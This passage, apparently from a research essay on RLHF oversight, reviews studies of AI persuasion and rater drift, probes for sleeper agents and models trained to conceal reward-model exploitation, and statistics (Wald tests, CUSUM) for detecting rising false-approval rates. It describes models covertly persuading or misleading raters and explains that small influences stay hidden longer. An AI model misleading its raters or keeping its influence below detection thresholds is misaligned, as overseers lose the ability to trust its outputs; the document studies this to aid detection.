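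Real people won't follow the formula exactly. A rater who notices the model's mistake may become stricter. If part of every shift were permanent, the total shift could grow without limit.

### Drift within one session

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), Glickman and Sharot tested whether people's own judgments drift as they work with a biased program. They first showed 50 people groups of 12 faces for half a second each and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. The correct answer was "more sad" half the time, but people chose it 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition program on these answers, and it chose "more sad" for 65% of new groups.

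Another 50 people practised alone, showed no overall lean towards either answer, and then judged 300 groups of faces in six blocks. Each time, they gave their own answer, saw the program's and could change theirs. When the program disagreed, they switched about a third of the time. The answers they gave before seeing the program's also drifted. The researchers repeated the experiment but misled participants about who had given the other answers.

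| Whose answers people saw | How the researchers described the source | "More sad" in the first block | In the last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program's | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| The program's | A person | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| Other people's | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% |

People who saw other people's answers, and were told that the answers came from people, did not drift significantly. So both the program's stronger bias and participants' belief that it was an AI seem to have contributed to the drift.

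The drift in the first row is about 0.04 points per judgment, so the 0.01 points in the earlier example is not unreasonably high, at least for a quick visual judgment. By the last block, people were already close to the program's own 65%, so they may not have drifted much further.

In a second task, people estimated what percentage of moving dots went from left to right. A biased program overestimated it by about 25 points. Fifty people worked with this program for five blocks, and their own estimates were biased by 5 points on average, with the bias growing by about one point per block. An accurate program made people's own estimates more accurate, so an AI can also improve a rater. People who had worked with both programs thought the accurate one had influenced them more, although the two had influenced them equally. Asking raters whether a model has changed their judgment may therefore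 reveal little.

Glickman and Sharot did not test how long the drift lasted. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether an AI's influence continued after the AI was taken away. Participants played clinicians and classified images of tissue by whether dark or light cells were more common. A fictitious AI gave correct advice on 50 of 60 images but was wrong on all ten with one particular mix of cells. In the first experiment, students with the AI's help misclassified 2.2 of those ten images on average, compared with 0.7 for students without it.

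In the second experiment, 199 people classified 60 images, and about half of the people had the AI's help. Everyone then classified 25 more images without it, and those who had used the AI kept making its errors. This is fairly close to a rater's task, because every image had a correct answer that a careful person could see. But both phases belonged to one experiment, so the result doesn't show that the errors last for days.

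Warnings can reduce the effect. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, found that participants copied fewer of the AI's errors, and repeated fewer of them later, if they had read that it was wrong 20% of the time instead of right 80% of the time. A general warning also helped, but people who received both the warning and the AI's advice still made more errors than people with no AI. The paper also cites a case study by Kwong and colleagues, in which a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions.

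### Teaching raters a different standard

Developers can deliberately change how raters judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, asked people to compare short routes taken by a delivery vehicle in a simple game. They taught one group of ten to prefer the route that had earned more points so far. They taught another ten to prefer the route that showed better decisions, including those whose benefits would come later. After training, each group's choices over 50 pairs fitted its rule better than an untrained group's did.

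The researchers then taught other people the same rules and tested them on a different game, about a spaceship. The points rule carried over, but the rule about decisions did not, perhaps because learning it had tired people out. In a separate experiment, displaying each route's points, or its distance from the best possible play, shifted people's choices towards whichever measure was shown, even though nobody had told them to use it.

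The experiments were meant to make ratings fit the training algorithm's assumptions without changing what people value. They show that raters can learn a standard and sometimes apply it to unfamiliar material. However, the raters did this after explicit teaching and practice, which a model does not provide when it merely optimizes for high ratings.

### Raters who drift on their own

Raters' preferences also change for reasons unrelated to the model. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart. They preferred the same answer both times in only 68% of 75 comparisons. Such random inconsistency makes rater drift harder to detect.

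Attention also changes during a session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examines image labels from 2,571 crowd workers, whose average accuracy was 94.9%. One worker was almost perfect for about 120 images and then became much less accurate. Another improved at first, declined in the second half and then partly recovered.

Hidden repeats can help separate inconsistency from drift. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of writing style, had two annotators label some items twice without knowing it. One kept the same label for 61 of 80 items and the other for 67 of 80. Few labels changed to or from "annoying", and the first annotator's changes were almost evenly balanced. The second annotator used "annoying" more often in a later batch, for 10.0% of recent papers, up from 5.6%. If a model had been involved, readers could easily have attributed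 that increase to it, so a test for rater drift needs a comparison group.

### How long persuasion lasts

Researchers have followed people for longer in experiments on political persuasion. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had each of 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations averaged nine minutes, and participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. The most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o, moved opinion by about 12 points, compared with 6 to 7 points for reading a 200-word message written by an AI.

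In a follow-up a month after one of the experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on participants' opinions remained. If the effect fades at a steady rate, its half-life is about three weeks. But with only one follow-up, we can't tell whether the effect fades steadily or drops quickly and leaves a permanent remainder.

A pilot experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, had more follow-ups. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot. One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health, while the other group's gave a balanced account. The first group's opinions were 0.17 standard deviations more favourable than the second's while the instructions were active, 0.10 three weeks later and 0.03 after about nine weeks, by which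 time the difference was no longer statistically significant. (A standard deviation measures how much people's opinions typically vary.) These figures also fit a half-life of three to four weeks. They make a large permanent effect unlikely but can't rule out a small one.

*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations with an AI reduced people's confidence in their political views for up to 21 days, but found no evidence that an AI could strengthen those views.

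Newer models may have a larger initial effect, though the evidence covers only immediate effects. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that conversations with AI in one experiment raised support for an immigration policy by an average of 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video.

Speed may explain part of AI's persuasive power. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI persuaded people more than human experts did, including professional canvassers and championship debaters. The evidence suggests that its advantage came from delivering more information quickly. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI limited to human response speed and message length.

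### Eight weeks of covert argument

The main experiment by Velez and colleagues tested whether influence builds up over weeks of ordinary use. Before it began, 3,160 American voters used a custom-built chatbot for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other participants used a normal chatbot, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

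| Measure of opinion | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Three-question index, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| The same questions on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Share of people taking the chatbot's side | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The 21 points count people who switched between support and non-support, so they are not comparable with the 12 points in the British experiments. The shift of 0.49 would be about 12 points on a 0–100 scale, close to the British result. The covert effect is so small that it could easily be zero on the measure in the last row.

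Weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the effect. This is only limited evidence against accumulation, because participants rarely encountered the chatbot's argument even though the experiment lasted a long time. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never encountered the topic. On average, each person had only 1.2 conversations in which the chatbot argued its assigned side.

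The researchers also compared people whose earlier conversations suggested many natural chances to raise the subject with people whose conversations suggested few. The first group had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations and the second had 0.78, but the effect was no larger in the first group. A difference of about one brief mention is a weak test of whether influence accumulates, and a rater may see dozens of a model's answers in a day.

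There is weak evidence that the covert effect faded quickly. It was 0.099 standard deviations among people who had a conversation where the subject could come up within 24 hours of the final survey, and 0.059 among those who had one within a week. These people were not randomly selected, so they may have differed from the rest in other ways. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but dropped it because the initial effect was so small.

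More frequent arguments might have had more effect, but participants would probably have noticed them. Even with so few arguments, the covert group was slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it.

### Why a political opinion differs from a verdict

Arguments about a political question can build on each other because the question stays the same from week to week. A rater usually faces a new question each time, so a false belief about one answer may never matter again. But habits could accumulate, such as trusting a confident tone or no longer checking quotations. The persuasion experiments did not measure such habits, so the half-life of about three weeks they found may not apply to raters.

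The news, friends and party loyalty also tend to pull political opinions back after they shift. A rater's standard may have nothing to pull it back if nobody checks the verdicts. But when a question has a correct answer, a rater's judgment can be corrected in ways a political opinion can't, because a program can fail a test or an expert can supply a trusted label.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. The model could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, but later corrections reversed the increase. Feedback from trusted labels might similarly correct a rater who has begun to accept a model's errors, if someone finds those errors.

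### When many raters shift together

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue that changes in individual raters may not cancel out over thousands of labels. They hypothesize that sustained stress or distressing material changes what raters prefer, perhaps towards answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. They have no direct evidence of this from people who rate outputs for RLHF. Most of their evidence on psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and it does not show how strain affects preferences between two answers.

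In this framework, if a fraction *f* of labels comes from raters in a changed state, and these raters choose a certain kind of answer more often by an amount *δ*, overall preference for that kind of answer rises by *f* × *δ*. For example, if 20% of labels come from such raters and they choose comforting answers 15 percentage points more often, overall preference for comforting answers rises by 3 points, such as from 50% to 53%. Collecting more labels under the same conditions won't reduce this shift.

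A reward model that learned even this three-point preference would score comforting answers about 0.12 higher. By Shapira and colleagues' formula, training at strength 4 would then raise the share of comforting answers from 30% to about 41%.

Raters who share working conditions also provide less evidence than the same number of independent raters. In an illustrative calculation by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much evidence as 48 independent raters. Checking whether raters agree with each other would not reveal a shift they have in common.

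The same arithmetic applies if the model is the cause rather than stress. A lobbyist who befriends one examiner leaves the others unaffected, but everyone who rates a model sees the same habits of style and argument. If those habits affect raters at all, they may change many raters in the same direction.

### Whether frequent contact accumulates

Glickman and Sharot showed that influence on visual judgments can accumulate over a few hundred contacts in one session. None of the experiments shows that influence keeps accumulating over weeks, or that working raters' judgments drift because of the model they judge. The evidence against accumulation is also weak, because the only experiment that ran for many weeks involved few persuasive contacts.

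A simple follow-up would be to retest participants like those in the faces experiment the next day, without the program. If the 61% had fallen back to 50%, the influence probably wears off overnight, and frequent contact would matter little beyond a single shift. If most of the drift remained, each day's contact could add to the last, and it might make sense to rotate raters as agencies rotate examiners, but over days instead of years.

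## Can the influence be detected in the interaction where it happens?

Rotating raters might limit drift, but it would not stop a rater from accepting a wrong answer on their first morning. Someone would have to catch that mistake during the interaction or in its record. The evidence they need depends on what they are looking for.

| What a check might find | What it requires |
|---|---|
| The output is wrong | A trusted label |
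| The rater wrongly approved the output | A trusted label and the rater's verdict |
| The model's presentation caused the approval | A comparison with verdicts on the same answer, presented neutrally |

An expert can show that a program is wrong by running it on difficult inputs until it fails. If a rater's approval of the program is recorded in the log, the expert has also found a misjudgment. But a tired rater might have approved it even if the model had given no explanation, so the misjudgment alone isn't evidence of persuasion.

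To find out whether the presentation mattered, researchers have to vary it and keep the answer the same. Suppose 60 of 100 raters approve a wrong answer that comes with the model's argument, and 40 of 100 similar raters approve the bare answer. The argument then accounts for at least 20 of the 60 approvals, but researchers can't tell from these figures which 20. Asking one rater to judge the answer with and without the argument doesn't fully solve this, because the first verdict may affect the second.

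### Why a complete record is not enough

Software can store every output, every verdict and the time each rater spent, but a rater who misses an error approves the output and has nothing to report. Asking raters to flag misleading outputs therefore finds only the ones whose errors they noticed. Reading the approved outputs may not help much either, because the same outputs can fool developers, as Wen and colleagues point out.

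*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether raters would notice a change to their own choice, which sounds much more obvious than a subtle error. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After half of the choices, a new page showed the response they had selected and asked them to explain why it was better. Four times per person, the page instead showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it. The page did not show the other response for comparison.

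Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs. Their explanations after unnoticed swaps were about as long as their other explanations and took about as long to write, so neither length nor writing time would have revealed the swaps.

| What the participant wrote after a swap | Number of swaps |
|---|---|
| That this was not the response they had chosen | 18 |
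| Reasons that fitted their original choice | 69 |
| Reasons that fitted the response they had rejected | 42 |
| Praise too vague to fit either response in particular | 71 |

One person chose a response that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. When they were then shown the other response, which said that Lucifer was a planet, they praised it as specific and accurate.

If the false choices had entered a training set, a program that compared each explanation with the recorded choice might have flagged some of the 69 cases in the second row, but it would have found nothing wrong with the 42 in the third. Most rating work doesn't ask for explanations. Participants showed more awareness when questioned at the end of the session, and nine who had not reported a single swap at the time described the trick. A developer could learn from these answers that something had gone wrong in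 the session, but not which verdicts to discard.

The experimenter changed what participants saw after they had chosen, but didn't try to persuade them of anything. Their original choices may have been sound, so the 91% figure doesn't measure how often raters miss a model's errors. Rating platforms also often keep both responses on the screen, which should make a swap easier to spot. Still, the experiment suggests that developers can't rely on raters to check their own judgments.

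Wu then tested 15 AI judges, which some developers use in place of human raters. Each judge compared two responses and explained its choice, and the experimenter then calmly told it that it had chosen the other response. Nine of the judges accepted this false claim in at most 1.5% of cases, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33%. Some judges relied on their earlier reasoning in the conversation to spot the false claim. When Wu removed that reasoning and left only the choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

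Social pressure worked far better. The experimenter described the judge's choice correctly but called the other response much better and suggested reconsidering, without giving a reason. Among the 13 judges with usable results, the median judge gave way 91.4% of the time. The judges included models such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so newer models may give way less often.

### What bad labels do to a reward model

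In a third experiment, Wu tested whether developers would notice bad labels from their effects. Wu trained two small reward models on 160,800 human comparisons after randomly swapping the preferred and rejected answers in some of them. With 10% of the labels swapped, the smaller model's accuracy on unaltered test pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points, which a routine quality check could easily miss.

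More sensitive tests did find the damage. When Wu compared five models trained on corrupted labels with five trained on the original labels, the difference was clear even at 10% corruption. Comparing just one model of each kind detected 10% corruption in 64% of cases and 20% corruption every time. Both tests need a reference model trained on labels known to be clean, which developers rarely have.

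The small fall in accuracy may be reassuring if the errors are random, since random errors largely cancel out and a 10% rate may do little harm. But a persuasive model would probably push labels in one direction, like the shared preference for agreement that Shapira and colleagues analysed. It might also succeed most often when the rater is undecided, and Wu found errors in such close cases especially damaging. Swapping the 30% of pairs that were the closest calls changed which answer the smaller model preferred in 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when Wu swapped the clearest 30%.

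### Looking inside the model

Even if raters can't report that they were misled, the model's internal activity might reveal it. A probe is a small program that reads this activity and estimates whether an output is deceptive. Once trained, it could score each output immediately, without a trusted label for that output.

The usual measure of a probe is its AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen bad output a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing scores 50%. One probe scored 99.3% on a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers deliberately trained to write flawed programs whenever a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on their own RLHF model. They replaced the original calculation with a small neural network and searched for the best settings, but the probe did hardly better than guessing.

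The two models may differ in what a probe can detect. A sleeper agent has to switch between writing normal and flawed programs, and a probe can learn to recognise the switch. A model rewarded for passing two easy tests has no such switch, and may write a wrong program without any internal sign that it is wrong.

The dispute over that model makes the probe's result harder to interpret. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna and colleagues found that the training had cut off many of the problem descriptions. If the model often lacked the information to tell a right program from a wrong one, the probe's failure is weak evidence about whether it would catch a model that has the information and misleads people anyway. Even so, a probe that catches deliberately trained deception may miss errors that arise in other ways.

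A later experiment came closer to the behaviour that RLHF might produce. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter model to exploit a list of supposed reward-model biases, such as higher scores for film recommendations and unnecessary decimal places, and to conceal that it was doing so. The model almost never disclosed this when questioned. But a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features revealed one feature that became active on the words where the model exploited a bias.

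That is detection within a single output, at a much finer scale than a verdict on the whole answer. But Sheshadri and colleagues already knew which biases to look for, and the same feature responds to chemistry terms and other technical content, so an alarm based on it would often be false. Researchers also deliberately taught this model its bad behaviour, as they did with the sleeper agent.

### The same answer, presented differently

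Two recent studies made the comparison needed to show that presentation affects verdicts. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had AI debaters argue over who was guilty in detective stories with known solutions. In some versions, one side used a rhetorical technique such as technical jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. Both sides had to stick to the facts of the story, and the side using the technique could be right or wrong. Each of 369 people read one debate and picked a culprit.

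The techniques moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Each of the four techniques seemed to help when analysed separately, but none of the individual effects was statistically significant. Speaking order mattered more, with people right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

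Only 30% of participants could say afterwards which side had used the technique. Those who could were less likely to agree with that side (48%, compared with 63% of the others), although people who already disagreed with a side may have been more likely to call it biased. The effect may be larger than in ordinary debates, because the researchers kept only manipulations that had swayed at least one of six AI judges. They also told the debaters which techniques to use, so the study can't show whether debaters would learn them through training.

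The experiment was an expensive way to test the effect of presentation, with a base pay of $4.50 for each judgment. It produced an average for the whole group, so it can't identify anyone who would have named a different culprit after reading the plain version.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared verdicts on a model's answers with and without its reasoning. Nineteen students judged answers to competition mathematics problems. They were right 83.6% of the time without the reasoning and 80.9% with it. That difference is too small in a study of this size to show that the reasoning hurt, but the reasoning clearly didn't help much.

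Zhu and colleagues ran their larger tests with AI raters. Rewriting the reasoning in a different style or having the model express its confidence more accurately did not help these raters catch errors. Adding outside information, such as the results of a fact-check or contradictions with the model's other attempts at the same problem, did help. The researchers also followed two models through training. For one model, they looked at wrong answers to school arithmetic problems that the raters had accepted without seeing any reasoning. Showing the raters the reasoning led them to the right verdict 72% of the time before preference training and 60% afterwards. This independently supports the idea that preference training can make errors harder to spot, though only for AI raters.

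### Sources, quotations and explanations

The most direct outside information for checking an AI's answer is the source text. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check short AI-generated answers about three articles on wildlife conservation. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and a third had an explanation written by an AI. The study reports how often each group judged answers correctly and how often it accepted them. From these averages, we can estimate how often each group accepted right answers and how often it accepted wrong ones.

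| What people could consult | Time per answer | Verdicts that were right | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 26% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 19% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 60% | 2% |

People with the AI explanation accepted about three times as many wrong answers as people with the three paragraphs, but the groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly because the explanations also stopped people from rejecting right answers. If only 5% of the answers had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, the explanation group would have been right about 95% of the time and the paragraph group about 84%. A developer who tracked overall accuracy would then have chosen the explanations.

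Irons and colleagues had told the AI to justify each answer, right or wrong, so these explanations were hardly an independent check. But they told participants that a different AI would check the answer and say whether it was correct. At the study's pay of $12 an hour, a judgment cost about 15 cents with the full article and 8 cents with the explanation. That saving was small given how many more errors participants missed with the explanation.

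People with the full article spent more time than people with the three paragraphs but were no better at catching errors, probably because they used much of the extra time searching. However, the full text gave the highest accuracy for answers that summarised several parts of an article. None of these studies varied time on its own.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found in an experiment with 308 people that explanations made them rely more on an AI's answers, whether right or wrong, whereas links to sources reduced their reliance on wrong answers. In a smaller study by the same researchers, people sometimes agreed with a wrong answer even after checking sources.

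Tools that only direct attention can also mislead. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked AI answers in which highlighting linked the reasoning to facts in the question. The highlighting cut their average time from about 62 seconds to 47 and helped them confirm right answers. But they recognised only 55% of the wrong answers, a smaller share than students without the highlighting did.

A quotation check takes less work than any of these, because software can instantly search a source for the quoted words. It would have exposed the invented quotations in Wen and colleagues' experiment, but not the real ones the model had cherry-picked.

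### Fact-checkers, experts and AI critics

Checking a claim against the open web takes much longer than checking it against one article. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI system fact-check 1,918 sentences from real answers by Gemini models. People working alone rated about 25 sentences an hour and were right 75.1% of the time. The majority verdict of several people was right 80.6% of the time, and the AI system was right 87.7% of the time.

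The AI system was much less accurate when its confidence was low. It was right on 60.5% of those 280 sentences, compared with 71.3% for the majority verdict of the human raters. The researchers therefore used the raters' verdict for these sentences and the AI's for the rest, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When the raters could also see search results and quotations that the AI had found, but not its verdict, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. Some of that gain may come from practice, since the researchers collected the assisted ratings later and the raters improved over time.

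The form of help mattered here too. Quotations and search results made people more accurate when the AI's hidden verdict was right and did not make them less accurate when it was wrong. People who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning did worse than unaided people on the sentences the AI had got wrong. In a later round, with more practised raters, the quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate overall.

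With quotations, people made about 15 ratings an hour on the difficult sentences, and the researchers collected about six ratings for each sentence, which took roughly 26 minutes of paid time. Rating only the 280 difficult sentences this way would take about 120 hours, compared with about 420 hours for having several people rate all 1,918 sentences unaided. Nearly 9% of the final verdicts were still wrong, and a typical chatbot answer contains many sentences.

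Experts don't necessarily do better when their task is to review someone else's judgment. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in some of an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, then asked experts to review the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They often recognised a problem but left their own rating unchanged. Teaching quality is partly a matter of opinion, so experts might catch more errors in a field with clearer answers.

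At those rates, a single flag would be hard to trust. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong. Experts would flag 22 of the wrong outputs and 95 of the correct ones, so fewer than one in five flagged outputs would actually be wrong. A second, more careful check of the 117 flagged outputs could remove most of the false alarms, but it would not catch the 28 errors the experts had missed.

A critic that argues against the model can also give raters information they lack. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about unfamiliar science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, then read a short debate between two copies of an AI model and choose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one of the statements and answered questions,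 the change in accuracy, from 51.3% to 48.8%, was not statistically significant.

This supports letting an opponent answer the model, but 57.6% is a modest result when guessing would score 50%. The people who read debates had started below 50%, so part of their gain could come from mistaken people becoming unsure and guessing. Combining several people's weighted votes brought accuracy to 65.3%. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance.

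### When one interaction is enough

A single interaction can show that an output is wrong if there is a decisive check that doesn't depend on the model's own account. For example, a program is wrong if it fails a test, and a quotation is wrong if the passage isn't in the source. These checks can't show that an output is right, because a program that passes a few tests may still be wrong. If the rater approved an output that fails, the same interaction also reveals the misjudgment, because comparing the result with the rater's verdict takes almost no effort.

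A single review is weak evidence when the only check is another person's opinion. Several people who consult the source separately can produce a reasonably trusted label, but this takes minutes or hours per output. They should form their view before reading the model's argument or the first rater's verdict, or they may repeat the same mistake. The facts needed to check personal advice may not exist until months later. An automatic filter can help with obvious cases, but in Williams and colleagues' booking experiment the model switched to a subtler behaviour that the filter missed.

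It is harder to show that the presentation caused a particular approval, but developers could come close by asking the rater for two verdicts. The rater would first judge the answer without the model's argument, then read the argument and judge again, much as Carro and colleagues recorded choices before and after a debate. If a rater rejects a wrong answer but approves it after reading the argument, the argument is the most likely reason, although the rater may have changed their mind for another reason.

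This works only if the answer can be separated from the argument for it. That is possible for a choice between two options, but in a letter of condolence or a long essay the presentation is most of the output, and there is no neutral version to compare it with. Asking for a verdict first may also prevent some of the influence the procedure is meant to measure. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on an AI's advice if they had to make an initial decision before seeing it.

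## How much influence can build up before the records expose it?

A developer who can't tell which approvals resulted from how a model presented its outputs may still notice that raters accept wrong outputs more often than before. A few extra approvals could be chance, so the developer needs to check enough cases to rule that out. Detecting a large rise in this false positive rate takes only dozens of cases, but detecting a small one can take tens of thousands.

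### Testing after every case

Suppose experts check a stream of outputs and the developer records whether raters accepted or rejected each wrong one. If the developer runs an ordinary significance test after every new case and raises an alarm at the first significant result, each extra test increases the chance of a false alarm. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) applied this method to the scores of an AI judge, using a test with a nominal 5% false-alarm rate. The method raised false alarms on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

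Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) sets out a test whose result can be checked after every observation. It compares two hypotheses, for example that raters accept 41.0% of wrong outputs and that they accept 65.1%, the rates before and after RLHF in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment. The test tracks a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the verdicts so far under the second hypothesis divided by their probability under the first. The ratio starts at 1. Each acceptance multiplies it by 0.651/0.41, or about 1.59, and each rejection by 0.349/0.59, or about 0.59.

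The developer raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 1/*a*, where *a* is the tolerated probability of a false alarm. If *a* is 0.001, the threshold is 1,000. If the rate is still 41%, the ratio behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets. The chance that the gambler ever reaches $1,000 is at most one in 1,000, however long they play.

If raters accept 39 of the first 59 wrong outputs, the ratio is about 1,900, which triggers the alarm. If they accept 24, the ratio is below 0.001.

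Wald's full test also has a lower threshold, at which the investigator stops and accepts the first hypothesis. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test*, the full test often needs, on average, at most half as many observations as a fixed-size test with the same error rates. A developer who wants to keep watching raters indefinitely can drop the lower threshold.

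### How many cases it takes

How fast the ratio grows determines the number of cases. Let *p* be the original false positive rate and *p* + *e* the rate under influence.

1. Taking logarithms turns the multiplications into additions. An acceptance adds ln((*p* + *e*)/*p*), a rejection adds ln((1 − *p* − *e*)/(1 − *p*)), and the alarm sounds when the total reaches ln(1/*a*).
2. Under influence, acceptances make up a share *p* + *e* of the cases. The average gain per case is therefore *D* = (*p* + *e*) ln((*p* + *e*)/*p*) + (1 − *p* − *e*) ln((1 − *p* − *e*)/(1 − *p*)).
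3. The average number of cases before the alarm is about ln(1/*a*)/*D*.
4. For small *x*, ln(1 + *x*) is close to *x* − *x*²/2. With this approximation the terms in *e* cancel, and *D* is about *e*²/(2*p*(1 − *p*)).
5. The number of wrong outputs to check is therefore about 2*p*(1 − *p*) ln(1/*a*)/*e*².

With *p* = 0.41 and *a* = 0.001, the top of this fraction is 2 × 0.41 × 0.59 × 6.91, or about 3.34. Multiplying the number of cases by *e* gives the number of wrong approvals added before the alarm, on top of the 41% that raters would have given anyway.

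| Rise in the false positive rate | Wrong outputs to check | Extra wrong approvals if experts check every case | If they check 1% at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.1 points | 59 | 14 | 1,400 |
| 2 points | 8,360 | 167 | 16,700 |
| 1 point | 33,400 | 334 | 33,400 |

The first row uses the exact formula for *D*, and the others use the approximation.

Small effects do more total harm before discovery than large ones. Halving a small effect halves the harm per case but quadruples the number of cases needed to detect it, so the total harm doubles. A model that blatantly misleads raters gains 14 extra approvals before it is caught, while one that shifts them by a single point gains 334.

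The last column is a hundred times larger because the test uses only checked cases. If 1% of cases were checked, raters would judge 836,000 wrong outputs before a 2-point rise triggered the alarm.

Experts also have to check many correct outputs to find the wrong ones. If 5% of outputs are wrong, finding 8,360 wrong ones means checking about 167,000. Participants in Irons and colleagues' study needed 46 seconds to check a short answer against a full article. At that rate, the work would take more than 2,100 hours.

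### When the influence starts later

Wald's test assumes that the rate has been the same since the first case, but influence may begin with a new version of the model. While raters remain at 41%, the ratio tends to shrink, and later influence must reverse that decline before the test can detect it. After 10,000 cases without influence, a test for a 2-point rise would need about 18,300 more cases to detect one, instead of 8,400.

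In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a remedy, the cumulative sum (CUSUM). It adds up the same logarithms but resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative, so a long quiet period can't delay the alarm. Lorden (1971) showed in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution* that, as the tolerated frequency of false alarms falls towards zero, no other method can do substantially better than this kind of rule in the worst case.

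*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) explains that the best achievable delay is again about ln(1/*a*)/*D*. But a CUSUM that runs forever will eventually raise a false alarm, so *a* now sets the minimum average number of checked cases between false alarms. A threshold of ln(1,000) guarantees only an average of at least 1,000 cases. For a small effect the actual gap is much longer, roughly a million cases for a 2-point rise.

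The detection delay is counted in observations, so how long it lasts depends on how often observations arrive. In one simulated run by Xie and colleagues, a CUSUM needed 60 observations to detect a shift too small to see in a plot of the data. They point out that this would take two months at one observation a day, or one second at 60 a second.

Real monitors can fall well short of the theoretical limit. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) studied how quickly a detector can identify that a language model has started making things up. At a tolerance of one false alarm per 100 tokens, the theoretical minimum delay was about 1.3 tokens. The best detectors missed more than two-thirds of fabrications and took 11 to 13 tokens to detect the rest. They fell short mainly because their scores captured less than a quarter of the available evidence. Counting acceptances avoids this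 loss of evidence, provided the counts and the original rate are accurate.

### The square-root limit

The same formula limits how much influence can stay hidden. If *n* checked cases have produced no alarm, a steady rise is unlikely to be much larger than

*e* = √(2*p*(1 − *p*) ln(1/*a*)/*n*)

Multiplying by *n* gives the total number of extra approvals among those cases:

*n* × *e* = √(2*p*(1 − *p*) ln(1/*a*) × *n*)

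With the same values as before, this is about 1.83 × √*n*.

| Wrong outputs checked without an alarm | Largest rise likely to stay hidden | Extra wrong approvals |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18 points | 18 |
| 10,000 | 1.8 points | 183 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.18 points | 1,830 |

Undetected influence can keep growing, but only in proportion to the square root of the number of checked cases, because a larger excess would stand out from random variation. Among 10,000 wrong outputs, chance typically moves the number of acceptances by about 49 in either direction, so an excess of 183 is nearly four times the typical variation.

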